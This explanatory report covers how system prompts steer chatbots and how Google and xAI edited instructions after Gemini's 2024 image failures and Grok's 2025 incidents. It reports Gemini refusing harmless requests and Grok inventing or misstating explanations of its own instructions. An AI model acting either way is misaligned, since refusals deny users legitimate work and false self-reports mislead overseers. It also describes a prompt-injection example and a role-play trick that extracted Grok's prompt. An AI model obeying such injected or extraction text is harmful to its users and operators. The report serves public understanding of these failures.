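# How Google and xAI rewrote their chatbots' instructions after public failures, 2024 to 2026

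## How written instructions steer a chatbot

A chatbot such as Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model's output depends partly on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and partly on the text it receives. The user writes only some of that text. Before every conversation, the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) adds a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave. The system prompt consists mostly of ordinary sentences, and the operator can rewrite it at any time.

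In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, because measures meant to show a range of people had produced historically inaccurate pictures. In February, May and July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reversed changes to the instructions for Grok, its chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. It began publishing those instructions after the May incident. Were the companies testing changes, measuring the effects and learning from them, or were they trying out unreviewed changes on the public?

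### What the model receives

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook of the company behind ChatGPT, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built an application on the model. People commonly call both the "system prompt". The user's messages, the model's replies, and the output of tools such as a web search come after these. Users typically see their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the rest exists.

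A user's question is added to hidden instructions that can run to thousands of words. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) found an average of 5,630 words in 155 system prompts for chat assistants. Most of these prompts are unverified leaks, so the figure is rough. Five prompts published by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, averaged about 3,080 words, while the leaked versions of the same five ran to about 20,000.

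Firebase's *Use system instructions to steer the behavior of a model*, a Google guide for programmers, compares the system prompt to a preamble that comes before anything from the end user. In an example from Google Cloud's *Use system instructions*, the system prompt makes the model a translator from English into French. When the user asks "Why is the sky blue?", the sample response is "Pourquoi le ciel est-il bleu ?", which translates the question instead of answering it.

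Another system prompt in the same guide tells the model to act as an upbeat music historian and to answer any question unrelated to music with "That is beyond my knowledge." Under that prompt, the model should answer the question about the sky with only that sentence, although the weights and the question are the same in both cases. Neither answer shows the user that the model was following an instruction.

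Neither of these system prompts directly contradicts the user. When instructions do conflict, the *Model Spec* ranks them by authority. Root rules, which only the *Model Spec* itself can set, come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages, and guidelines. Guidelines are style defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Tool output and quoted text have no authority.

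OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the ranking allows a small set of fixed rules alongside a larger set of defaults. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse, but a user who asks for help with a bomb should be refused. Giving text such as search results the lowest rank matters for security, because a model that gave all text equal weight might obey instructions contained in those results. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reprints an example in which a user asks for a basketball score and one search result contains an order to email the user's conversation history to an attacker.

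Companies train models to respect this precedence, because putting the instructions first in the text is not enough to secure it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared a model trained on examples of the ranking with one that only had the ranking written into its system message. The trained model followed the ranking far more reliably, and adding the written rule to that model sometimes helped further.

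The system prompt normally outranks the user, but models do not always follow this ranking. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models of the time and found that they applied it inconsistently, even in simple conflicts about formatting. Those models are now old, and OpenAI reports broad improvement since then in its own tests. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give the user's request too much weight against the system prompt, and OpenAI writes that its models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*.

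### Four places to change behaviour

An operator who dislikes a chatbot's answers can retrain the model, edit the system prompt, alter users' requests before they reach the model, or control which posts and web pages the model retrieves. The comparison below is a rough judgment.

| Place | Speed | Cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Slow: a training run, then a release | High: data, computing time, testing | Possible if the operator kept the old weights, but the update's good changes go too |
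| System prompt | Minutes | The time it takes to write a sentence | Easy: put the old text back |
| Rewriting of requests | Minutes for a written rule, longer for code or a second model | Low to moderate | Easy for a written rule |
| Retrieved posts and pages | Constant change without any action by the operator | Almost nothing for outsiders who write them; filtering costs the operator | Poor: the operator can block a page but not edit it |

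An episode at OpenAI allows a loose comparison of retraining with prompt editing. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that caused ChatGPT to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the start of the rollback to 28 April. The rollback replaced the whole model with an older version.

OpenAI also changed the system prompt. Software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the launch version of the prompt had "unintended behavior effects" and that a first fix had gone out overnight. The two corrections came so close together that an outsider cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

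Prompt rewriting means automatically changing or adding to a user's request before it reaches the model that answers or draws. The user sees the original request and the result, but not the rewritten version. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, says in the company's own explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, that Gemini's image feature was built on a separate model, Imagen 2. Requests therefore had to pass from the chat application to the image model, and software could have added words on the way, for example by changing "football players" to "football players of several ethnicities". Raghavan blames "tuning" but does not say where in this process it was applied, so his explanation does not establish whether requests were rewritten.

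A product's system-level instructions are everything the operator wrote to steer it, in system prompts and in text added to requests, as distinct from what the model learned in training.

Unlike the other inputs, retrieved text can change a chatbot's behaviour while the operator does nothing. In a later entry, Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by xAI about Grok 4, the model it released in July 2025. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Although the fault came from web pages, xAI responded to both problems by adjusting the prompts, because it could change those quickly.

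A company can change a chatbot's behaviour in several ways, so an observer can easily misidentify which one it used. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok had stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the system prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control. The guess is reasonable, and it implies that a chatbot's behaviour can change even when its system prompt does not.

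### Quick to change, hard to foresee

An edit to a system prompt takes effect quickly because the operator's servers attach the current text to each conversation, and the model does not store it. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes this for Claude, whose web, desktop and mobile apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation. Once someone replaces the stored text, the next conversation anywhere can begin with the new version, without users installing anything or the model's weights changing. Neumann and colleagues contrast this with retraining and changes to program code, which take longer to deploy.

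An operator can slow the spread of a change with a staged rollout, which releases it to a small share of users first and to more only if it passes checks, but the mechanism doesn't require this.

Such edits are also routine. Patsakis and colleagues counted about 1,300 words added or removed per release across 12 dated versions of the prompt that Anthropic published for its Sonnet models.

Software teams usually keep files of this kind under version control, which saves every past version. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes its date and the lines added or removed. xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, where anyone can read the commits. A commit from 9 July 2025, which Neumann and colleagues reproduce, deletes a sentence telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. Rolling back a system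 prompt can be as simple as restoring the text from before a commit, but this doesn't remove answers already given, including those Grok posted publicly on X.

Careless edits are as easy to make as corrections. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee made the February change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI had a review process in May, but said that someone had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

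Predicting what an edit will do is much harder than making it. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, says that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". For example, according to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours.

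xAI traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another asked it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last asked it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, and the last two would look harmless in most products.

xAI said the lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its other values and to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The effect of an instruction to match a post's tone depends on whether the post is, say, a joke or an extremist rant, and the instruction's writer cannot know in advance which posts the chatbot will answer. xAI's staff found the lines only after the public had seen the result, using ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions and checked what changed.

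This explanation comes from the company whose chatbot failed, and Engadget's quotation identifies the lines but includes no measurements and omits the newer wording. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that xAI had just added instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. How much each set of lines contributed is unknown. The general mechanism, in which instructions combine with each other and with retrieved posts, is plausible whichever set contributed more.

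Training also makes it harder to predict how a model will respond to its instructions. On 12 July, Musk said that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the trained model underneath (Maginative, 2025). According to OpenAI, a model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in situations that training did not include. A newly edited system prompt can create such a situation.

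Length makes these problems worse. Of the 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected for all kinds of products, 286 contain language calling for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 contain both an instruction to ask clarifying questions and an instruction not to. These pairs don't necessarily contradict each other, since a prompt may call for short chat replies and long reports. But someone who adds a sentence to a long prompt has to consider how it will interact with thousands of words that other people wrote for other purposes.

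### The four episodes

Google's pause began on Thursday 22 February 2024, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported. Raghavan's explanation came the next day. The February 2025 date below is when Babuschkin replied publicly, and the other dates are when the changes were made.

| Date | What went wrong | What the company did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | Gemini drew historical scenes with people of the wrong ethnicities | Google paused all images of people | Raghavan; Fox Business |
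| 23 February 2025 | An edit made Grok ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | xAI reversed the edit after users pointed it out | Fortune |
| 14 May 2025 | An "unauthorized" edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted | xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts | The Decoder |
| 7 July 2025 | Outdated instructions returned, and Grok posted antisemitic replies | xAI paused the replies, removed the old code and published the new prompt | Engadget |

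## Google's diversity instructions and the 2024 pause

Google wanted Gemini to avoid a well-known fault of image generators. They learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and when a request leaves a detail open, they tend to fill it in with whatever is most common in the collection. According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator after it created a female pope* (2024), the newspaper tested Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source generator, and found that it produced only non-white people for a person receiving social services, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white. In the same investigation, a request for "a productive person" produced only white people, almost all of them men, as Robertson points out in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*.

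Image generators can default to women as well as men. In an early trial of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, the people tended to be white, young and female, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how filtering the training data created or amplified demographic biases. One likely reason is that women appear in a disproportionate share of sexual images, so a strict filter for such images also removes many pictures of women.

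### OpenAI's remedy of 2022

OpenAI made its image generator's output more diverse by adding words to users' requests, which was less work than rebalancing billions of captioned pictures. On 18 July 2022 it announced a "technique" for DALL·E 2 that applied whenever a request described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* gives "firefighter" as an example. The one result it reports is that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure doesn't measure how often the diversity was wrong for the request.

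OpenAI did not explain the technique, but users worked it out the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the unfinished request "a sign that spells". DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". The software had evidently added these words to the end of the request, and the model had drawn them as the sign's text. A spokesperson then confirmed the practice to New Scientist (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022). When a request described a generic person, the system added a race and a gender, weighted according to the world's population.

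Offert and Phan object that this "did not fix the model but the user". Their objection is partly political, since they think such quick fixes mainly protect the company. It is also practical, because the model's skew remains in the weights. Requests that the rule misses still get the old default, and the rule adds unwanted words to requests that it catches by mistake.

By October 2023, ChatGPT was rewriting requests for OpenAI's image model, DALL·E 3, and its system prompt told it to describe people more diversely where the user had left this open. OpenAI warned in the *System Card* that automatic rewriting could change what a request meant. Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or given human characteristics to things that weren't human.

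OpenAI also scored several versions of the rewriting on how closely they matched its intended behaviour, using a scale that is only good for comparisons. The tuned system prompt alone scored 64.0, and adding a second model to rework the text raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned prompt alone because of trade-offs with speed and user experience. Four months before Gemini could generate images of people, OpenAI had published both the method and a warning about how it goes wrong.

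### From a request to a picture

Google's chatbot began making images on 1 February 2024, for English requests first, as Google's *Release notes* record. It was still called Bard, and became Gemini a week later. If it worked with Imagen 2 as ChatGPT did with DALL·E 3, a request for a German soldier from 1943 would have gone through these steps:

1. Gemini's language model received the request along with Google's instructions for making images.
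2. It wrote a fuller description for each picture. Under a general rule to vary the people, the descriptions might have been of a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, all in German uniforms of 1943.
3. Imagen 2 drew each description as written.
4. The user saw the original request and the pictures, but not the descriptions.

One of Robertson's colleagues at The Verge got similar pictures from Gemini's mobile app. The system can produce them without malfunctioning, because the language model follows the rule, the image model follows the description, and neither is instructed to check the result against the history of the German army. OpenAI's 2022 weighting would give even less accurate results for this request. Most of the world's people are not white and about half are female, so few of the soldiers would be white men. It is not known whether Gemini used any such weighting.

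Google's explanation never confirmed that Gemini rewrites users' requests, and reporters differed in how firmly they said it does. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* blamed the stage where Gemini adds its own interpretation to the request, but noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) said in its text only that Gemini "seems to" insert diversity terms. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* treated the rewriting as a fact. The newsletter also advertised a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why Gemini rewrites requests, though this is the hosts' wording and not an admission by Hassabis.

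Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding terms to users' requests, or might have been generating more pictures than it showed and ranking those showing darker skin higher. The second method would change what users saw without changing their requests if, for example, Google generated ten pictures and showed only the top four.

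Rewriting explains the soldiers better than reordering does. Reordering alone would have required Imagen 2 to draw Black and Asian soldiers of Nazi Germany from an unaltered request, which is unlikely for a model trained mostly on ordinary captioned pictures. Gemini's replies also fit rewriting. When Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, the chatbot introduced the results as images of "diverse" senators, so the variety was already in the text the language model wrote. Google may still have done both.

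The exact wording of any instruction remains unknown. At least one user got Gemini to print what looked like its image guidelines, including a general rule about varying gender and ethnicity. The Guardian's *‘We definitely messed up’* (2024) cautions that nobody can be sure this text is accurate, because the model could have made it up. The text resembles instructions that users had extracted from OpenAI's system, and Ars Technica found it consistent with how system prompts usually work. Both points are weak evidence that the text is real, since a language model that invents a system prompt will probably invent a typical one. It is also unknown whether the real instruction contained exceptions, who approved it, or whether it changed during the three weeks the feature was live.

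### Raghavan's two faults

On 23 February, the day after the pause, Raghavan gave Google's account of what went wrong. He said that users who ask for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people, but that those who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. According to Raghavan, Gemini's tuning made no allowance for cases that should clearly not show a range, and the model also became much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests altogether.

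A rule like OpenAI's applies when the user has not named a race or gender, so it needs an exception for requests that imply them. Robertson's request for "a US senator from the 1800s" mentioned neither, but the date settles both almost completely. The request produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women, but no woman served in the Senate until 1922, and the first was white.

Ars Technica suggested telling the system not to insert diversity when a request has a historical subject. This would have prevented the worst pictures, but making every Viking and every pope white would sometimes be wrong too. The Washington Post noted that Viking trade routes reached Turkey and North Africa, and that there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. Several African cardinals were considered contenders for the papacy, so a Black pope was plausible, though a female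 pope was not.

Gemini's over-caution was a separate fault, and Raghavan says less about it. Fox Business reported that when Fox News Digital asked for a picture of a white person, Gemini said it could not help because the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes". A rule about variety cannot explain this refusal, because the user had specified the race. Raghavan writes that the caution grew "over time", but doesn't say how long that took or what change caused it.

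Some refusals may also have been part of the repair. On 21 February the desktop version refused to show Robertson German soldiers from the Nazi period or an American president from the 1800s. Google announced the same day that it was working to improve such depictions "immediately". To a user, a hasty block on sensitive historical subjects would look the same as an over-cautious model.

### Six months instead of a few weeks

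Google first responded publicly on Wednesday 21 February, saying that Gemini's wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep designing for its global user base on open-ended requests and would tune further for historical ones. He called this "iteration on feedback". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google paused all images of people the next morning and promised an improved version "soon".

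The pause affected more requests than the fault did. Google could have blocked only historical requests, or removed the rule about variety and temporarily accepted Imagen 2's old defaults. It didn't explain why it did neither. Removing the rule would have brought back the problem it was meant to solve, and might not have stopped the refusals.

On Monday 26 February, Hassabis said at a conference in Barcelona that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly" and that he hoped to have it back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks" (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’*, 2024). Faus's *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) and Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) also reported the forecast.

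Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff the following evening. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, printed the whole memo, which covered Gemini's text answers as well as its pictures. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, technical recommendations, robust evaluations, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) described the memo as pledging a relaunch in the coming weeks, but the printed text sets no date and says that Google will keep at it "for however long it takes". The relaunch took longer than a few weeks.

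At an event for programmers on 2 March, Google cofounder Sergey Brin said that the company had "definitely messed up on the image generation", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as adding that Gemini should already be at least 80 percent better on the test cases Google had covered. The fuller transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI* places this figure in a passage about the text models, so it is not evidence that Google had nearly fixed image generation, which was still switched off.

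Google did review the feature before release. SiliconANGLE (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that images of people went live only after several internal reviews, which did not test all the ways the feature might misfire. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the people doing this work at Google probably lacked the resources to do it correctly in the time available. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, blamed the race with OpenAI in an interview with The Guardian. Both were judging from outside Google. Still, a tester looking for requests that would break a rule about ethnic variety might well start with Nazi Germany, the subject of the request that failed.

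Some of Pichai's promises led to visible changes. In April, he told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind, closer to where it builds its models. Other responsibility teams had already joined the central Trust and Safety group. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming. Pichai presented the whole reorganisation as a way to work faster and more simply, so the Gemini failure was probably not the only reason for it.

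The pictures took much longer. In an interview published on 8 May, Pichai said that Google was retraining the models "from the ground up" and again predicted a return in a few weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). A week later, Creative Collaboration's *Google still hasn’t fixed Gemini’s biased image generator* (2024) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the feature was still off. If Pichai's description is accurate, Google was using the slowest and most expensive way to correct a model.

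Google announced on 28 August 2024, 188 days after the pause, that Gemini would again generate images of people. The feature, using a new model called Imagen 3, would start with paying subscribers in English and gradually reach others. Google's *New in Gemini* excludes photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles. It gave no scores for historical requests and did not explain how Gemini would now decide when variety was appropriate. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that free users began to get the feature about a year after the pause.

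This release was much more cautious than the one in February, with fewer users and the option to halt it. But the image model, the tests and the permitted subjects had all changed, and Google may have changed the instruction too. Outsiders who judged the new pictures to be better therefore couldn't tell whether a better-written instruction was the reason.

### Political bias or a badly written rule

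Critics such as Elon Musk, whose own company was selling a competing chatbot, called Gemini "woke" and racist. In their view, its pictures reflected what Google's staff believed. Google's executives said the aim was sensible but the rule was clumsy. Albergotti largely agreed with the executives, writing that the controversy "isn't really about bias" and that the errors lay in the guardrails around the model. The executives stood to benefit from this explanation, so it needs checking against what Gemini did.

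The pictures of German soldiers are evidence against a political plan, because it's hard to see what cause they would serve. A picture of Black and Native American women in the Senate of the 1800s doesn't help the people it depicts either, since, as Robertson argues, it hides the fact that the Senate excluded them. A rule applied without regard to context would produce both kinds of picture.

According to Creative Collaboration, Gemini drew a racially mixed group when asked for a Roman legion but only Black people when asked for Zulu warriors. These results fit both the double standard a critic might see, in which only white groups need diversifying, and a rule that applied only when the user had left ethnicity open. Such a rule would give these results because "Zulu" names an ethnic group and "Roman legion" does not.

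Gemini's refusals to show white people are the best evidence that it was biased. Users reported many of them, and Platformer cites the technology newsletter Stratechery as finding that Gemini seemed to refuse every attempt to picture white men. A badly written rule about variety would not explain these refusals. The over-caution Raghavan described would, but only if Gemini was more cautious about one race than about others, and his post doesn't explain why it would be. Training against racial stereotypes may have taught the model to treat "white" in a request as a warning sign. That effect could be unintended and still be a bias in how Gemini treated its users.

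The refusals were not universal, however. Before Google switched the feature off, a reporter for The Washington Post tried six requests that named no race, including ones for a teacher and a handsome man, and white people appeared in the results. Robertson's request for the Founding Fathers returned almost only white men. These tests rule out a complete ban on white people at the time the reporters ran them, but they are weaker evidence about the preceding days, because Google had already announced that it was working on a fix. The viral pictures are imperfect evidence too, because people chose the most absurd results to share, and the Associated Press, in *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*, could not verify which requests had produced them.

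When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied in text that this was difficult to say. NPR found that the answer had changed by the following week. No instruction about the ethnicity of people in pictures could have caused the original answer. Brin admitted that Google had not fully understood why Gemini "leans left in many cases", and added that this was not the intention. The Guardian included the remark in its account of the pictures, but in the Ben's Bites transcript Brin is talking about text. His remark is an unusually frank concession of political bias in the text model, but it does little to explain the pictures of German soldiers.

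Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, blamed Google's culture and called for Pichai to go. On this view, members of a team with similar politics may not think to try a request that would embarrass the team, or may not want to be the one to raise it. This is a plausible explanation for how several reviews missed the problem, but so is a shortage of time. We can't tell which is right without the records of those reviews.

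A badly specified rule is the more likely cause of the false historical pictures, and it would explain them without any political motive. It does not explain the refusals, and some unintended bias against requests for pictures of white people seems likely there. The clearest test for that bias would have been to send Gemini the same request many times, changing only the race, and count the refusals. Google could have run this test before launch or published the result afterwards. After 22 February, nobody outside the company could run it on the version that had failed.

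Even if the failure is explained in purely technical terms, Google still had to make a value judgment about what "a person walking a dog" should look like when the user doesn't say. Copying the training data would also have been a choice. Google never gave up its preference for variety in response to open-ended requests. Krawczyk defended it the day before the pause, and in May Pichai still described the mistake as one of degree, telling Bloomberg that Google had "overapplied" an attempt to serve users around the world, as Business Insider reported.

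## Grok's unreviewed edits of February and May 2025

Musk had called Gemini "woke" and promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots like it. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, and within days users were sharing answers in which it condemned Musk and Donald Trump. xAI staff responded by editing Grok's instructions. One edit was an official fix, but the company said another was a single employee's idea.

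### Two patches in three days

When users asked Grok who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Trump. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that when The Verge asked who deserved it purely for their influence on public discourse and technology, Grok named Musk. Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added a line to the system prompt as a quick fix and promised a permanent one after finding the cause.

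A user persuaded Grok that it was a different AI, called TROK, whose job was to analyse Grok 3. Grok then printed its instructions, which *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) reproduces. If a user "asks who deserves the death penalty or who deserves to die", Grok should answer "As an AI, I am not allowed to make that choice." The instructions give the current date as 21 February. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, found that the line about the death penalty was there on the 21st but not on the 20th.

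A chatbot can misreport its own instructions. The prescribed answer matches what users received after the patch, so that part of the wording is fairly reliable. The condition for giving it may be a paraphrase, because the user had asked Grok to rewrite its instructions as structured data.

The patch also didn't fix whatever had made the model choose those two names. Mowshowitz called it a band-aid and noted that it failed on tiny variations of the question.

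On Sunday 23 February, users found another line: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." An X user's post, reproduced by Latin Times, placed it in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. If a user asked who spread the most disinformation on X, Grok would search as usual but would then be instructed to disregard any source that accused either man. Its answer would still seem to rest on an ordinary search.

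The instruction did not work properly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reprints a Business Insider report in which Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title. Grok 3 could also display its reasoning before an answer, and users could read the instruction there.

### Babuschkin's account

Babuschkin confirmed the edit the same day. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it. He described the employee as a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). eWeek quotes him as saying that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help.

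Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the line, which The Decoder reports was part of a larger update. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the employee asked nobody. Both could be true if the reviewers skimmed a long list of changes and overlooked one sentence, but then the employee had followed at least some of the normal procedure, and the reviewers share the blame.

Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly, but rejected the explanation about culture. If a newcomer who doesn't understand the company's values can deploy a new prompt alone, the company's procedure is at fault. Mowshowitz also suspected that the employee had understood the culture well enough and was doing what they assumed leadership wanted. There is no direct evidence of this, though the timing makes it believable. Two days earlier, xAI had openly added a line that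 stopped Grok from naming the same two men when answering a different question, and an employee could easily have taken that as a precedent.

Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", since users had been able to read the prompt and object. He wrote in a now-deleted post, preserved in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. Yet the text that the TROK user extracted includes an order never to reveal or discuss the instructions. Babuschkin said this order only kept Grok from bringing them up unprompted. That may be true, since Grok revealed them readily, but an instruction to discuss them only on request would have had the same effect without seeming secretive.

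Restoring the old text changed Grok's answers only temporarily. Nolan reported on 24 February that when Fortune put the question to Grok, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation", though he was "not the top dog". In the April tests already mentioned, The Decoder got evasive answers from both Grok 2 and Grok 3.

### The edit of 14 May

The May episode concerned "white genocide", in this case the false claim of a campaign to exterminate white farmers in South Africa. The subject was already in the news because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. On 13 May, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The person who posted it claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's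 *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. Later that day, Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, noticed that the account kept bringing up South Africa. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to "white genocide", according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes a similar response to a video of a kitten playing with water. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok apologised and then often went off topic again.

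Many of the replies did not endorse the claim of white genocide. In one quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Grok gave a baseball player's statistics, then moved on to farm murders and added that official data show these are part of wider crime. If whoever made the edit wanted Grok to promote the claim, the edit only partly succeeded.

xAI's statement about the incident gives the time of the edit but not of its removal. 404 Media describes the replies as lasting "all afternoon" on Wednesday. If that means afternoon on the US east coast, the edit was live for at least six hours and perhaps for ten or more. The replies then stopped, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

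Outside experts suspected the system prompt before xAI confirmed that it was the cause. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions, whereas the system prompt is placed before every question and could disturb any answer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought additional training could also have gone wrong and made the model apply a new pattern everywhere. He said that if the prompt was responsible, xAI had released the change without enough testing.

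xAI posted its statement late on Thursday 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. VentureBeat reprints it in full. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke xAI's internal policies and core values. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's existing code review for prompts.

This description does not explain why an instruction about one political topic affected replies about other topics. The editor may have forgotten to limit it to questions about South Africa, much as Google's rule on diversity seems to have lacked an exception for history, or the limit may have been there and the model may not have followed it. The instruction's text would help settle this, but xAI did not release it. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a purported version of the wording, which Platformer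 warns against trusting. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok told some users it had been instructed to treat "white genocide" as real, but told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

xAI probably removed the edit sooner because it was clumsy. If Grok had raised the subject only when asked about South Africa, few people would have found the replies odd, and the new text might have stayed in place for weeks.

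### The Holocaust answers

On 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews were murdered in the Holocaust. Grok replied that "mainstream sources" put the figure at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", since numbers can be manipulated for political ends. It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. Such evidence does exist, including Nazi records and survivors' testimony. Czopek classes the answer as Holocaust denialism.

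The next day, Grok told another user that an unauthorized change on 14 May had made it question mainstream narratives, and that the fault had been corrected by 15 May. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes this reply. Futurism (2025) quotes two more, one blaming a "programming error" and a rogue employee, and the other defending the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

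All of these explanations came from the chatbot. The Decoder noted that, as of 19 May, xAI had not said whether the Holocaust answer was related to the edit. Grok has no memory of the prompts it ran under on earlier days, but it can search X, where xAI's statement and many posts about it were available by then. Its replies are therefore poor evidence of the cause. For instance, xAI's statement does not mention a "rogue employee".

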